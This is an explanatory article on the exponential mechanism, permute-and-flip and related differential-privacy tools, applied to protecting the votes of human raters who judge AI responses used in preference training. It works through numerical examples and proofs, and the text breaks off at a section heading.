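# The exponential mechanism and the privacy of raters who judge AI behaviour

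## Raters' votes, model training and differential privacy

The exponential mechanism chooses one item from a list when the choice depends on confidential data about people. It scores every option and draws one at random, favouring those with higher scores, and sets the odds so that no single person's data can shift them by much. The method satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy that Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006. In 2025, the US standards institute NIST described differential privacy as relatively mature and already in use at large technology companies and the US Census Bureau, though a lack of standards made it harder to adopt well.

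AI developers collect confidential choices of this kind when they recruit people, known as raters, to judge a model's responses and then train the model on those judgements. Suppose that 100 raters read the prompt "Would universal basic income help the US economy?" and three candidate responses. Response A argues that it would, B argues that it would not, and C sets out both cases without taking a side. Each rater votes for one. A receives 40 votes, B 35 and C 25, so the developer trains the model to answer more like A. The problem is how to do this without letting anyone work out how a particular rater voted.

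The prompt comes from *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a project at OpenAI that recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four responses to each of up to 20 prompts on which people's values differ. In a follow-up, 982 people ranked three responses per prompt. An average of 16.7 participants worked on each CoVal prompt, so each person's judgement weighs far more than it would in a panel of 100.

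### From votes to a trained model

A language model first learns from large amounts of text, and post-training then turns it into a usable assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into instruction tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference fine-tuning uses raters' votes, and Lambert associates it with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify. The basic-income question belongs there because no program can check which of the three responses is right.

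The usual raw material is the pairwise comparison: a prompt, two responses, and a mark showing which of the two a person preferred. A vote for A in the three-way contest supplies two of these, A over B and A over C. To turn comparisons into numbers, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a reward r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

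The predicted chance that a rater picks A over B depends only on how far A's reward exceeds B's. It is 50 percent when the rewards are equal, 73 percent when the gap is 1 and 88 percent when the gap is 2. In the example, 53 percent of the 75 raters who chose either A or B chose A, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.13.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard way of putting this formula to work. The developer fits a reward model, often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, so that the observed comparisons come out as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. The reward model can then score responses that no rater has seen. Next the developer adjusts the policy π, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, to maximise

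average reward of π's responses − η × KL(π ‖ π0).

Here π0 is the reference model, the model before preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)) over the responses y that π produces. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they differ more. η (β in many papers) sets the strength of this KL penalty. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or end up producing only a few high-reward answers.

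Rafailov and colleagues also found a shorter route, direct preference optimisation or DPO. For any reward function, the penalised objective has an exact solution, in which π(y) is proportional to π0(y) × exp(r(y)/η). Solving that equation for the reward gives r(y) = η log(π(y)/π0(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. Bradley–Terry contains only differences between rewards, so the constant cancels, and the developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons by minimising

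−log σ( η log[π(y_w)/π0(y_w)] − η log[π(y_l)/π0(y_l)] ),

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the current policy ranks the pair wrongly. The developer no longer needs a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning stage, a saving that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits with simpler and more stable training.

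In this loss the rater's contribution is tiny. It consists entirely of which response carries the label y_w and which carries y_l.

### Why a vote can be sensitive

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) starts from that observation and describes DPO as a standard method. Jiang and colleagues argue that the prompts and responses in a typical data set are public or machine-written, so adding noise to hide them makes the model worse without protecting anyone's privacy. In the TL;DR summarisation data that OpenAI used, for example, the prompts are public Reddit posts, a language model wrote the candidate summaries, and the annotators added only their choices. But an annotator's choice on a politically or ethically charged prompt can expose their stance, beliefs or group membership, which Jiang and colleagues warn could lead to harassment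 or employment discrimination. They see particular risk in healthcare, finance and legal assistance.

This argument is about what could happen, and its strength depends on the prompt. A preference between two summaries of a Reddit post reveals almost nothing about the rater. A vote for response A is some evidence that the rater favours basic income, but an opponent of the policy might also pick A because it is better written.

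However, weak evidence about a rater accumulates across votes. One person in the OpenAI study could rank responses to twenty prompts, and *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), a paper on modelling individual annotators, warns that repeated behaviour may reflect sensitive demographic, cultural or ideological patterns. A wrong inference can also do damage. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, imagine a man who buys bread for years and then almost stops. An analyst who concludes that he has diabetes harms him even if the conclusion is wrong.

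The votes a developer learns most from also tend to be the sensitive ones. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses as the participants, using the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements clustered on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

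Deleting raters' names is not enough to protect their privacy. Dwork and Roth recount how researchers identified Netflix subscribers in a supposedly anonymous set of film ratings by matching it against public entries in the Internet Movie Database. Three film titles with approximate viewing dates can be enough to identify a person. Twenty votes on contested prompts could likewise identify a rater to anyone who knows a few of that rater's answers.

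Label privacy protects only the rater's judgement and treats prompts and responses as public. It suits the 100-rater case but not a data set in which patients wrote the prompts about their own illnesses, a limit that Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. It also does not protect free text. OpenAI's participants explained their rankings in their own words, and an explanation can reveal more than the ranking does.

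### The public, the developer and the other raters

A developer may release a trained model, a tally or the data themselves to the public. OpenAI released its data, and anyone can download a 16-megabyte annotator file from Hugging Face's *coval / annotators.jsonl* page. Once raw judgements are public, adding noise in later training cannot hide them. If a developer releases only the model, attackers can still probe it for traces of its training data.

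If raters trust the developer but not the public, the developer can collect the true votes and add randomness before releasing anything. This arrangement is usually called the central model, and Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023) study it in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*. The raw votes stay on the developer's servers, where staff and intruders could reach them. Near, Darais and colleagues caution in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* that differential privacy does not necessarily protect stored data if somebody hacks the server.

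A rater who distrusts the developer needs the local model, in which the rater's own device randomises the vote before sending it. This is safer but less accurate, because every vote carries its own noise. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) also describes distributed models, which make a different assumption about who controls the raw data. Dwork and Roth mention one possibility, in which the participants run a cryptographic protocol among themselves instead of relying on a trusted data holder.

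The other raters know their own votes and can see the published result. Participants in the CoVal study did not see the criteria that others had written, which kept their work separate during the exercise but could not stop them from drawing conclusions afterwards. If 99 of the 100 raters pool their votes and count 39 for A, a published total of 40 reveals that the last rater also voted for A. Dwork and Roth describe this as a differencing attack. The same leak occurs without collusion if a developer publishes one tally before a rater withdraws and another afterwards.

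Publishing only the winner is safer, but it can still reveal a rater's vote. If the other 99 votes split 37 for A, 37 for B and 25 for C, an outright win for A reveals that the last rater chose A. Dwork and Roth prove that every deterministic rule can reveal a vote this way unless it ignores the votes altogether. If we start with votes that make A win and change them one at a time until B wins, at some step a single vote changes the result. An observer who knew the other 99 votes at that step would learn that vote. A privacy guarantee that holds whatever the observer already knows therefore requires randomness.

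### Neighbouring data sets, ε and δ

Differential privacy compares what a procedure does on two almost identical data sets. For label privacy, two data sets are neighbouring if they contain the same prompts, responses and raters and differ in one vote. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring data sets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

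The probabilities come from the procedure's random draws, with the votes held fixed. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so changing one vote can neither raise nor lower the probability of any result by much.

When δ = 0, ε alone limits the ratio between the two probabilities. Jiang and colleagues restate this limit in terms of an observer's beliefs. The observer may start with any odds on which of two responses a rater voted for, and seeing the output can multiply or divide those odds by at most e^ε. The figures below follow from the definition.

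| ε | Largest probability ratio, e^ε | A result with probability 1% can rise to | A 50% belief about a vote can rise to | A 10% belief can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.7% |

At ε = 0.1 the observer learns almost nothing about the vote. At ε = 1 the output can be useful evidence, though far from proof. At ε = 8 the guarantee still allows an observer who first thought the vote unlikely to become nearly certain of it. These limits apply to the worst possible pair of data sets and the most revealing output, and a procedure with ε = 8 may leak much less in practice. Dwork and Roth similarly note that missing a given bound can mean anything from a meaningless breach to complete disclosure. Even so, a developer who can offer raters only ε = 8 has proved very little about how well their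 votes are protected.

The allowance δ covers rare outputs that violate the limit on the ratio, and it has to be very small. Suppose the developer picks one of the 100 raters at random and publishes that person's name and vote. Each rater has a 1 percent chance of exposure, so the procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, even though it fully exposes one rater every time. Dwork and Roth therefore call values of δ around one divided by the number of records very dangerous, and ask for values smaller than the inverse of any polynomial in that number.

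The definition of neighbouring data sets determines what the guarantee hides. Dwork and Roth treat two data sets as neighbours if one contains a single record that the other lacks, so their guarantee also hides whether a person took part. Label privacy hides how a rater voted but not whether they took part, which may be acceptable for a paid panel whose membership is not secret.

### Randomised response

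The simplest procedure that meets the definition comes from social surveys about embarrassing or illegal conduct. Each respondent flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. Someone whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" does so with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the survey is differentially private with ε = ln 3, about 1.1. A "yes" doesn't prove that the respondent did what the survey asks about, because the coins could have produced that answer.

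For a vote between two responses, the general version keeps the true vote with probability

q = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and flips it otherwise. The flip has probability 1/(1 + e^ε), and dividing one by the other gives exactly e^ε. At ε = 0.1 the device keeps the vote 52.5 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. At ε = 1 it keeps 73.1 percent of votes, and at ε = 8 it flips about one vote in 3,000. With three responses, the device can report the true choice with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 2) and each of the other two with probability 1/(e^ε + 2), which preserves the same ratio.

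The developer knows q and can correct for the flips in aggregate. Suppose 60 of 100 raters truly prefer A to B. At ε = 1 the developer would expect about 54.6 reports for A, because flipping pulls results towards an even split. Subtracting 100 × (1 − q) from the number of reports for A and dividing by 2q − 1 recovers 60 on average.

In any single run, the corrected count will miss that average, typically by about 10 votes at ε = 1, which is as large as A's lead over an even split. The typical error falls to about 0.2 votes at ε = 8 and rises to about 100 votes at ε = 0.1, where the estimate is worthless for a panel of this size. As a share of the panel, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so 10,000 raters at ε = 1 would bring it down to about 1 percent.

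### Post-processing and composition

Nothing computed from a private procedure's output alone can weaken the privacy guarantee. To prove this post-processing rule, let f be any later computation, S any set of final results, and T the set of private outputs that f maps into S. The final result is in S exactly when the private output is in T, and the definition of differential privacy already limits how much one vote can change the probability of T.

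If the developer picks the winning response privately and trains on it, the privacy guarantee for those votes also covers the trained model and every text that users later draw from it. The guarantee holds only if the developer keeps the random numbers secret and never goes back to the raw votes, even to check whether the random draw chose well. By the same rule, as Chowdhury and colleagues note, protection in the local model of differential privacy implies protection in the central model, since everything the developer does with randomised votes is post-processing.

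Each further release based on the votes weakens the privacy guarantee. Under basic composition, if the procedures have parameters (ε1, δ1), (ε2, δ2) and so on, their combined outputs satisfy differential privacy with the sum of the ε's and the sum of the δ's. A developer might choose a winner at ε = 1, publish an approximate tally at ε = 0.5 and fit a reward model to the same votes at ε = 1. The total is 2.5, and the permitted probability ratio rises from 2.7 for the first release alone to 12.2 for all three. Privacy losses from repeated passes through the votes during training add up in the same way if each pass draws fresh noise. Dwork and Roth also prove sharper rules that give a smaller total when there are many releases.

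The values of ε add up over the uses of a single vote. When randomised response at ε = 1 is applied to a hundred votes from a hundred people, the total for each person is 1, because each vote goes through the procedure once. But a person who casts twenty votes needs rater-level privacy, a guarantee that covers everything one rater contributed.

### What others can still infer

Dwork and Roth illustrate the limits of what differential privacy protects with a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows a man smokes may then raise his premiums. The study has affected him, but it would have reached the same conclusion without his records, so under differential privacy, the effect is not a breach of his privacy.

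The same holds for raters. Suppose the developer publishes, under a strong differential privacy guarantee, that raters under 25 favoured response A by nine to one. A colleague of a 23-year-old rater will guess that she voted for A, and will probably be right. The colleague could guess the same preference for a 23-year-old who never took part. A definition of privacy that ruled out such inferences would prevent anyone from learning anything about people in general from the study.

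Differential privacy limits how much a rater's own vote can change her risk of harm. Suppose that if she voted for B, she would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing her job over whatever the developer released. At ε = 0.1, voting for A instead would raise that chance to at most about 1.1 in 1,000. But if an employer reads the published pattern and comes to distrust everyone under 25, a rater under 25 would be affected even if she had voted differently or stayed off the panel.

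## How the exponential mechanism chooses among options

If the raters trust the developer with their true votes, the developer can count them exactly and randomise only the final choice, which takes far less noise than randomised response. *Differentially Private Selection using Smooth Sensitivity* (2025) calls the exponential mechanism the de facto standard for doing this.

### The pricing problem

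Many private methods add noise to a number. If 45 raters chose response A, a developer can publish 43 or 48 and readers still learn roughly how popular A was. This does not work for publishing the chosen response itself, because a response, unlike a count, cannot be shifted slightly.

Even when the choice is a number, adding noise to it can make it useless. McSherry and Talwar (2007) describe this problem in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, using auctions of goods in unlimited supply, such as music files, where the seller wants the single price that brings in the most revenue. One bidder can change the best price a lot, and a slight change in the price can reduce the revenue from optimal to zero.

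Suppose that 51 customers would pay up to 50 cents for a song and another 50 would pay up to $1. At 50 cents, all 101 buy it and the seller earns $50.50. At $1, only 50 buy it and the seller earns $50, so the best price is 50 cents. If one of the 50-cent customers were willing to pay $1, revenue at $1 would rise to $51 and the best price would double. Noise added to the price to hide this customer's change would have to be on the scale of 50 cents, but nobody would buy the song even at $1.01.

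McSherry and Talwar scored each price by the revenue it would bring in. The customer who doubled the best price added one dollar to the revenue at $1 and did not change the revenue at 50 cents. One person can change which option scores highest while barely changing any option's score. If the odds of choosing each option change only gradually with the scores, one person cannot change the odds by much either.

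### From scores to probabilities

Let s(D, y) be the score of option y on the data set D, and let Δ be the sensitivity, the most that one person's data can change the score of any option. The exponential mechanism picks y with probability

Pr[y] = exp(ε × s(D, y) / 2Δ) / Σ exp(ε × s(D, z) / 2Δ),

where the sum runs over all k options z. The top line is the weight of option y, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. When each rater votes for one response, the score is the number of votes and Δ is 1, because changing one vote moves any count by at most one. Other scores can take more work to bound.

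For the exponential mechanism to be private, the developer must fix the list of options without looking at the votes. If the developer first dropped the responses that received no votes, everyone would know that somebody had voted for the winner. A lottery in which each response's chance equals its share of the votes would not be private for the same reason, since a response with no votes could never win.

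In *Choosing things privately with the exponential mechanism*, the privacy blogger Ted shows how the exponential shape follows from the privacy requirement. In the example, readers vote for the best science-fiction books of the year. The leading book has 50 votes, another has 49 and a third has 47. With ε = ln 2, one additional voter may at most double any book's chance of selection. One more vote would bring the second book level with the leader, so its current chance must be at least half the leader's. The third book is three votes from a tie, so its chance can be as low as an eighth of the leader's. A book's chance halves again with each further vote it trails by.

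Avigad (2008), in a lecture also titled *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, gives the 2007 version of the weight as exp(ε × s) multiplied by a base measure μ(y), which can favour some options before any data come in. That version guarantees differential privacy with parameter 2εΔ. Replacing its ε with ε/(2Δ) and giving every option the same base measure produces the formula above. Smith (2023), in *Selection Problems, the Exponential Mechanism, and Report Noisy Max*, notes that the same distribution is also called the Gibbs distribution or softmax outside the privacy literature.

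### Proof of the privacy guarantee

The probability of any option y is a weight divided by a sum. Changing one person's data, which turns a data set D into a neighbouring data set D′, can change both the weight and the sum.

The scores s(D, y) and s(D′, y) differ by at most Δ. The two weights therefore differ by a factor of at most

exp(ε × Δ / 2Δ) = e^(ε/2).

The same limit applies to every term in the sum, so the two sums also differ by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). At worst, the weight of y rises by that factor while the sum falls by it, and the probability of y changes by

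e^(ε/2) × e^(ε/2) = e^ε.

The probability of any set of options is the sum of the options' probabilities, so the limit also holds for sets. The mechanism therefore satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0. The proof doesn't depend on what the options are, and Smith notes that it extends to infinite lists and continuous ranges as long as the normalizing sum, or the integral that replaces it, is finite.

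### When the 2 can be dropped

The 2 in the formula allows for a person who raises some scores and lowers others. If one person can only move all the scores in the same direction, the developer can use the weight exp(ε × s/Δ) and get better accuracy for the same ε. In Ted's poll, an additional voter can multiply a book's weight by e^ε but can't reduce the sum of the weights, so the book's probability rises by at most a factor of e^ε. Another book's probability may fall because the sum has grown, but by no more than the same factor.

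Label privacy covers a change in one rater's vote, which takes a point from one response and gives it to another. Ted points out that the 2 in the exponent's denominator has to stay in this case. Suppose that A has 45 votes, B has 35 and C has 20, with ε = 0.5. Without the 2, B would win with probability 0.67 percent. If one rater then moved from A to B, that probability would rise to 1.80 percent, a factor of 2.7. The privacy guarantee allows a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65.

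In general, the developer can replace 2Δ with the spread between the largest and smallest changes that one person can cause across the options. Adding a vote changes one count by 1 and the others by 0, so the spread is 1. Changing a vote moves one count up by 1 and another down by 1, so the spread is 2.

Smith describes another exception, which applies when the normalising sum is the same for every data set. The sum then cancels out of the ratio of probabilities, so the weights can use the whole of ε. Randomised response is an example. The entire data set is one rater's vote, and an option scores 1 if it matches the vote and 0 if it doesn't. With three options, the sum is e^ε + 2 whatever the vote, so the mechanism gives exactly the probabilities of three-way randomised response.

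### One hundred raters

Suppose the 100 raters who judged the basic-income responses split 45 for A, 35 for B and 20 for C. At ε = 0.5, each vote multiplies a response's weight by e^0.25, or about 1.28. B is 10 votes behind A, so its weight is e^−2.5 = 0.082 times A's. C is 25 votes behind, so its weight is e^−6.25 = 0.0019 times A's. If A's weight is set to 1, the three weights add up to 1.084, and dividing by that total gives A a 92.2 percent chance of being chosen. The table also shows the results at other values of ε and when one rater moves from A to B.

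| ε | Votes for A, B, C | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45, 35, 20 | 52.8% | 32.0% | 15.1% |
| 0.1 | 44, 36, 20 | 50.7% | 34.0% | 15.3% |
| 0.5 | 45, 35, 20 | 92.2% | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 44, 36, 20 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 45, 35, 20 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 44, 36, 20 | 98.2% | 1.8% | under 0.1% |

At ε = 0.5, the switch divides A's chance by 1.05, multiplies B's by 1.57 and multiplies C's by 1.22. All three factors are below the limit of 1.65. C's chance rises although its votes stay the same, because A's loss makes the normalising sum smaller.

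An observer might know the other 99 votes and think the last rater equally likely to have chosen A or B. If the developer announces that B won, the observer's belief that this rater chose B rises from 50 to 61 percent. If the developer announces A, which is far more likely, that belief falls to 49 percent. The mechanism also protects the last rater when the other 99 votes split 37, 37 and 25. Announcing the true winner would then reveal that rater's vote, but under the mechanism at ε = 0.5, a win for A raises the observer's belief that the rater chose A only from 50 to 56 percent.

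Because the mechanism protects raters' privacy by choosing at random, it sometimes picks the wrong response. At ε = 0.5, B beats the more popular A about once in 13 runs. At ε = 0.1, A wins barely half the time, and C, which four out of five raters rejected, wins more often than one time in seven. The developer cannot rerun the mechanism until A wins, because that would amount to publishing the true winner.

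More raters help because, if the vote shares stay fixed, the probabilities depend only on ε multiplied by the number of raters. A panel of 500 that splits 225, 175 and 100 at ε = 0.1 produces the same odds as the panel of 100 at ε = 0.5. With the same vote shares and ε = 0.5, but as few raters per prompt as CoVal had on average, A would win only about half the time.

### How far the choice can fall short

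The exact odds depend on all the scores, but a general bound needs only the number of options. Let s* be the best score. An option that falls short of it by t or more has a weight of at most exp(ε(s* − t)/2Δ), and there are at most k such options. The sum of all the weights is at least the weight of the best option, exp(ε × s*/2Δ). Dividing one by the other gives

Pr[shortfall ≥ t] ≤ k × exp(−εt/2Δ).

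If we set the right-hand side equal to a small probability p and solve for t, we find that with probability at least 1 − p, the chosen option's score falls short of the best by at most

(2Δ/ε) × ln(k/p).

With three responses, ε = 0.5 and p = 0.05, this is 4 × ln 60, or about 16 votes. With 1,000 responses, it is 4 × ln 20,000, or about 40 votes. At this ε, doubling the number of options adds fewer than three votes to the bound, while halving ε doubles the bound. The table gives the bound for p = 0.05, in votes and as a share of the panel.

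| Options | ε | Shortfall in votes | Share of 100 raters | Share of 1,000 | Share of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 82 | 82% | 8.2% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 16 | 16% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 8% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 198 | no guarantee | 20% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 40 | 40% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 20% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

These figures overstate the risk. For the 45/35/20 panel at ε = 0.5, the upper bound on the probability that A loses is 25 percent, but the actual probability is 7.8 percent.

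The slow growth with k matters most when a rater can affect many scores at once. Smith imagines a class choosing a mascot name from 100 candidates, with each student voting for as many names as they like. At ε = 0.5, the exponential mechanism has at least a 99 percent chance of picking a name within 37 votes of the most popular. If the class instead published all 100 tallies with enough noise to protect each student's privacy, the error on each tally would be about 200 votes, because a single student can change every tally.

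A long list of options does little harm to accuracy if many of them are good. In Avigad's account of the 2007 accuracy result, the bound depends on the fraction of options that score close to the best, and the number of options, k, matters only when very few do. A developer who expanded a list of 10 responses to 1,000 by adding 99 rewordings of each, each with the same score as the original, would lose no accuracy.

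*Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions* (Roth, 2014) applies the bound to the pricing problem, with n bidders who each value the good at no more than $1. The seller lists n evenly spaced prices and scores each one by its revenue, which one bidder can change by at most $1. Rounding the ideal price down to the nearest listed price costs at most $1 in total, and the random draw costs an amount of order ln(n)/ε. With 10,000 bidders and ε = 0.5, the total loss is about $50 with probability 95 percent, however large the best revenue is. Roth compares this private auction, which gives bidders a small incentive to lie, with the best auction then known that gives them none, where the loss grows with √n.

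### Lower bounds

No method with δ = 0 can avoid the growth with ln k. Suppose that n raters all choose the same response, and that some private method finds it at least half the time, whichever response it is. Changing all n votes turns a panel that unanimously backs A into one that unanimously backs any other response, and each change alters the probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε. So even when everyone backs A, each of the other k − 1 responses must have a probability of at least e^(−εn)/2. Together they can have at most one half. It follows that

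n ≥ ln(k − 1)/ε.

For 1,000 responses and ε = 0.5, any such method needs at least 14 raters. The exponential mechanism needs 28, twice that minimum, to give the unanimous choice an even chance of being selected. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) states more generally that the error must be at least of order ln(k)/ε when δ = 0, and so describes the exponential mechanism as optimal up to constant factors.

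Researchers call this kind of proof a packing argument, and it fails once δ is above zero, because even a tiny δ can exceed e^(−εn)/2. Steinke and Ullman (2017) therefore used a different argument in *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Selection*. In their problem, each person has a yes-or-no answer for every one of k options, much like a rater who approves or rejects each response, and the task is to find j options whose approval rates are close to the highest. They measured how far each person's answers on the selected options exceed the population average. Privacy keeps this excess small because the selection can hardly depend on any one person, but accuracy makes it large because an accurate selection picks options that did well in this sample. Both can hold only if the number of people is at least of order √j × ln k, at ε = 1 and with an average error of one tenth per selected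 option.

Repeated use of the exponential mechanism achieves that rate. With δ = 0, the number of raters required rises to order j × ln k. Bafna and Ullman (2017), in *The Price of Selection in Differential Privacy*, proved that j × ln k is also necessary with a positive δ if the developer wants an error smaller than ordinary sampling error. For a developer who wants just one response and can accept a rough answer, privacy doesn't make the requirement grow faster with k. The number of raters has to grow with ln k even without privacy, because in a long list some unpopular responses will do well by luck.

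*Privately Learning Thresholds* (2019) describes a variant called the choosing mechanism and notes that its accuracy does not worsen as the number of options, k, grows. The variant allows a positive δ and works for scores of "bounded growth", where each person can raise the scores of only a few options, as in a tally with one vote per rater. This is consistent with Steinke and Ullman's result, because in their problem one person can raise the scores of all k options.

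These bounds assume that a trusted collector holds the true votes. If each of the 100 raters in the 45/35/20 panel instead used three-way randomised response at ε = 0.5, A would come out ahead of B only about 59 percent of the time. *Tight Lower Bounds for Locally Differentially Private Selection* (2018) shows that the number of raters needed grows exponentially faster with the number of options when there is no trusted collector than when there is a trusted collector.

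### Report-noisy-max

A developer can use report-noisy-max to get the same kind of result without calculating any probabilities. It adds independent noise to each score and reports only which option has the highest noisy score. *The Permute-and-Flip Mechanism Is Identical to Report-Noisy-Max with Exponential Noise* (Ding, Kifer and colleagues, 2021) lists three versions, which use Gumbel, Laplace and exponential noise, each with a scale of 2Δ/ε.

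Adding independent Gumbel noise to each option's score and choosing the option with the highest result reproduces the exponential mechanism exactly. If G is Gumbel noise with scale β, then Pr[G ≤ x] = exp(−e^(−x/β)), so e^(−G/β) behaves like the waiting time until an alarm that rings at random at an average rate of 1. Adding G to a score s changes the rate to e^(s/β). The option with the highest noisy score has the alarm that rings first, and the probability that an alarm rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. When β = 2Δ/ε, this probability matches the exponential mechanism's formula.

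Laplace noise is symmetric around zero. In the 45/35/20 case at ε = 0.5, it makes A win about 90.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than the exponential mechanism does. Smith writes that the Laplace version performs better in practice, but McKenna and Sheldon (2020), in *Permute-and-Flip*, found that each method does better on some sets of scores. For a panel in which everyone votes once, the Laplace version has one advantage, which is that the developer can publish all the noisy counts as well as the winner for the same ε. A changed vote changes two counts by one each, so Laplace noise with scale 2/ε is enough to protect the whole tally. This doesn't work for the mascot vote, where one student can change every count.

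A developer who keeps the noisy scores secret can still publish the gap between the two highest, which shows roughly how close the top two options were. Ding and colleagues cite an earlier result that publishing this gap causes no additional privacy loss. Publishing the highest noisy score itself does cause additional loss.

### Permute-and-flip

Exponential noise, despite its name, does not produce the exponential mechanism. Ding and colleagues proved that it produces a newer and better method, permute-and-flip, which McKenna and Sheldon had introduced separately. Permute-and-flip puts the options in random order and goes through them one at a time, flipping a biased coin for each. The chance of heads for option y is

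exp(ε(s(y) − s*)/2Δ),

and the first option to get heads wins. The best option always gets heads, so the procedure always ends.

In the 45/35/20 case at ε = 0.5, A's coin always lands heads, B's lands heads with probability 0.082, and C's with probability 0.0019. B can win only if it comes before A in the random order, which happens half the time, and then gets heads. B therefore wins about 4.1 percent of the time, compared with 7.6 percent under the exponential mechanism. A wins 95.8 percent of the time. The exponential mechanism would need ε of about 0.63 to choose A as often.

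McKenna and Sheldon show that the exponential mechanism is equivalent to drawing an option at random, flipping the same coin as in permute-and-flip, and putting the option back if the coin lands tails. A poor option can therefore be drawn repeatedly until its coin lands heads, whereas permute-and-flip removes an option after one tails.

Permute-and-flip achieves this gain by using more of the change in probability that ε allows. When one rater moves from A to B, B's chance of being chosen rises from 4.10 to 6.76 percent, a factor of 1.648, just inside the limit of 1.649. Under the exponential mechanism, the factor was 1.57.

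McKenna and Sheldon proved that permute-and-flip's expected error and its chance of exceeding any given error are never larger than the exponential mechanism's. The accuracy bound above therefore also applies to permute-and-flip. The improvement approaches a factor of two when the best option is far ahead. It shrinks towards zero when many options are close behind, because drawing the same poor option twice is then unlikely anyway.

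They also computed the expected error of both methods on five standard data sets, each divided into 1,024 bins. For finding the fullest bin in one data set at ε = 0.04, the exponential mechanism's error was 1.84 times that of permute-and-flip, and it would have needed 27 percent more ε to match it. For finding the bin containing the median at ε = 0.01, its error was 1.93 times that of permute-and-flip.

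Permute-and-flip leaves little room for improvement among methods that treat all options alike, ignore a constant added to every score, and never make an option less likely when its score rises and the others fall. McKenna and Sheldon found that, on a grid of possible scores, no such method has a lower average error than permute-and-flip when ε is at least 0.96. At smaller values of ε, permute-and-flip's error exceeded the best possible by at most about 1 percent in their measurements.

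*On the Optimality of the Exponential Mechanism*, by Aldà and Simon, proves that the exponential mechanism has the smallest possible average error for certain problems in which the possible outputs are the same as the possible data sets and have a highly symmetric structure. In these problems the normalising sum is the same for every data set, so the 2 is unnecessary. A single rater's vote is such a case, so randomised response is the best private way to report one vote. A panel's tally lacks this symmetry, so the result does not rule out permute-and-flip doing better there.

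### Which method to use

For a short list of responses, permute-and-flip is the better choice, and recent work has begun to adopt it. *Differentially Private Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (2026) uses it in the form of report-noisy-max with exponential noise, and cites its advantage over the exponential mechanism. But the exponential mechanism remains the benchmark for new methods. *Nearly-Optimal Private Selection via Gaussian Mechanism* (2025) comes within a small factor of the exponential mechanism's error using only Gaussian (bell-curve) noise.

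The exponential mechanism also works when there are too many options to add noise to every score. Ted notes that it can choose from a continuous range, such as every real number between 0 and 1. Ding and colleagues give the example of publishing statistics on how often people choose the same passwords, which has far too many possible outputs to list. The researchers who solved that problem used the simple formula for the exponential mechanism's probabilities. Of the three noisy-max versions, only the Gumbel one has such a formula.

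In their standard form, all of these methods use a single Δ for the whole list. If one rater could change the score of one response by 10 points and the scores of the others by only 1, the developer would have to set Δ to 10 and accept a shortfall ten times as large as with a Δ of 1. *Private Selection with Heterogeneous Sensitivities* (2025) reviews alternatives that account for such differences, including a generalised exponential mechanism by Sofya Raskhodnikova and Adam Smith.

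## How much one rater can change the score

A developer can use the exponential mechanism with any score whose sensitivity Δ is finite. It picks good responses reliably only if their lead over the rest is large relative to Δ, because a response that scores t points higher than another is exp(εt/2Δ) times as likely to be chosen. The idea of matching randomness to sensitivity comes from *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of their 2006 paper. Because a more sensitive score requires more randomness, only some ways of combining a panel's judgements are useful.

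Δ measures only how much scores change when the data changes. As Dwork and Roth point out, scores can differ by any amount from one option to the next. The song seller's revenue drops from $50 to nothing when the price rises from $1.00 to $1.01, but that drop does not raise Δ.

### Common scoring rules

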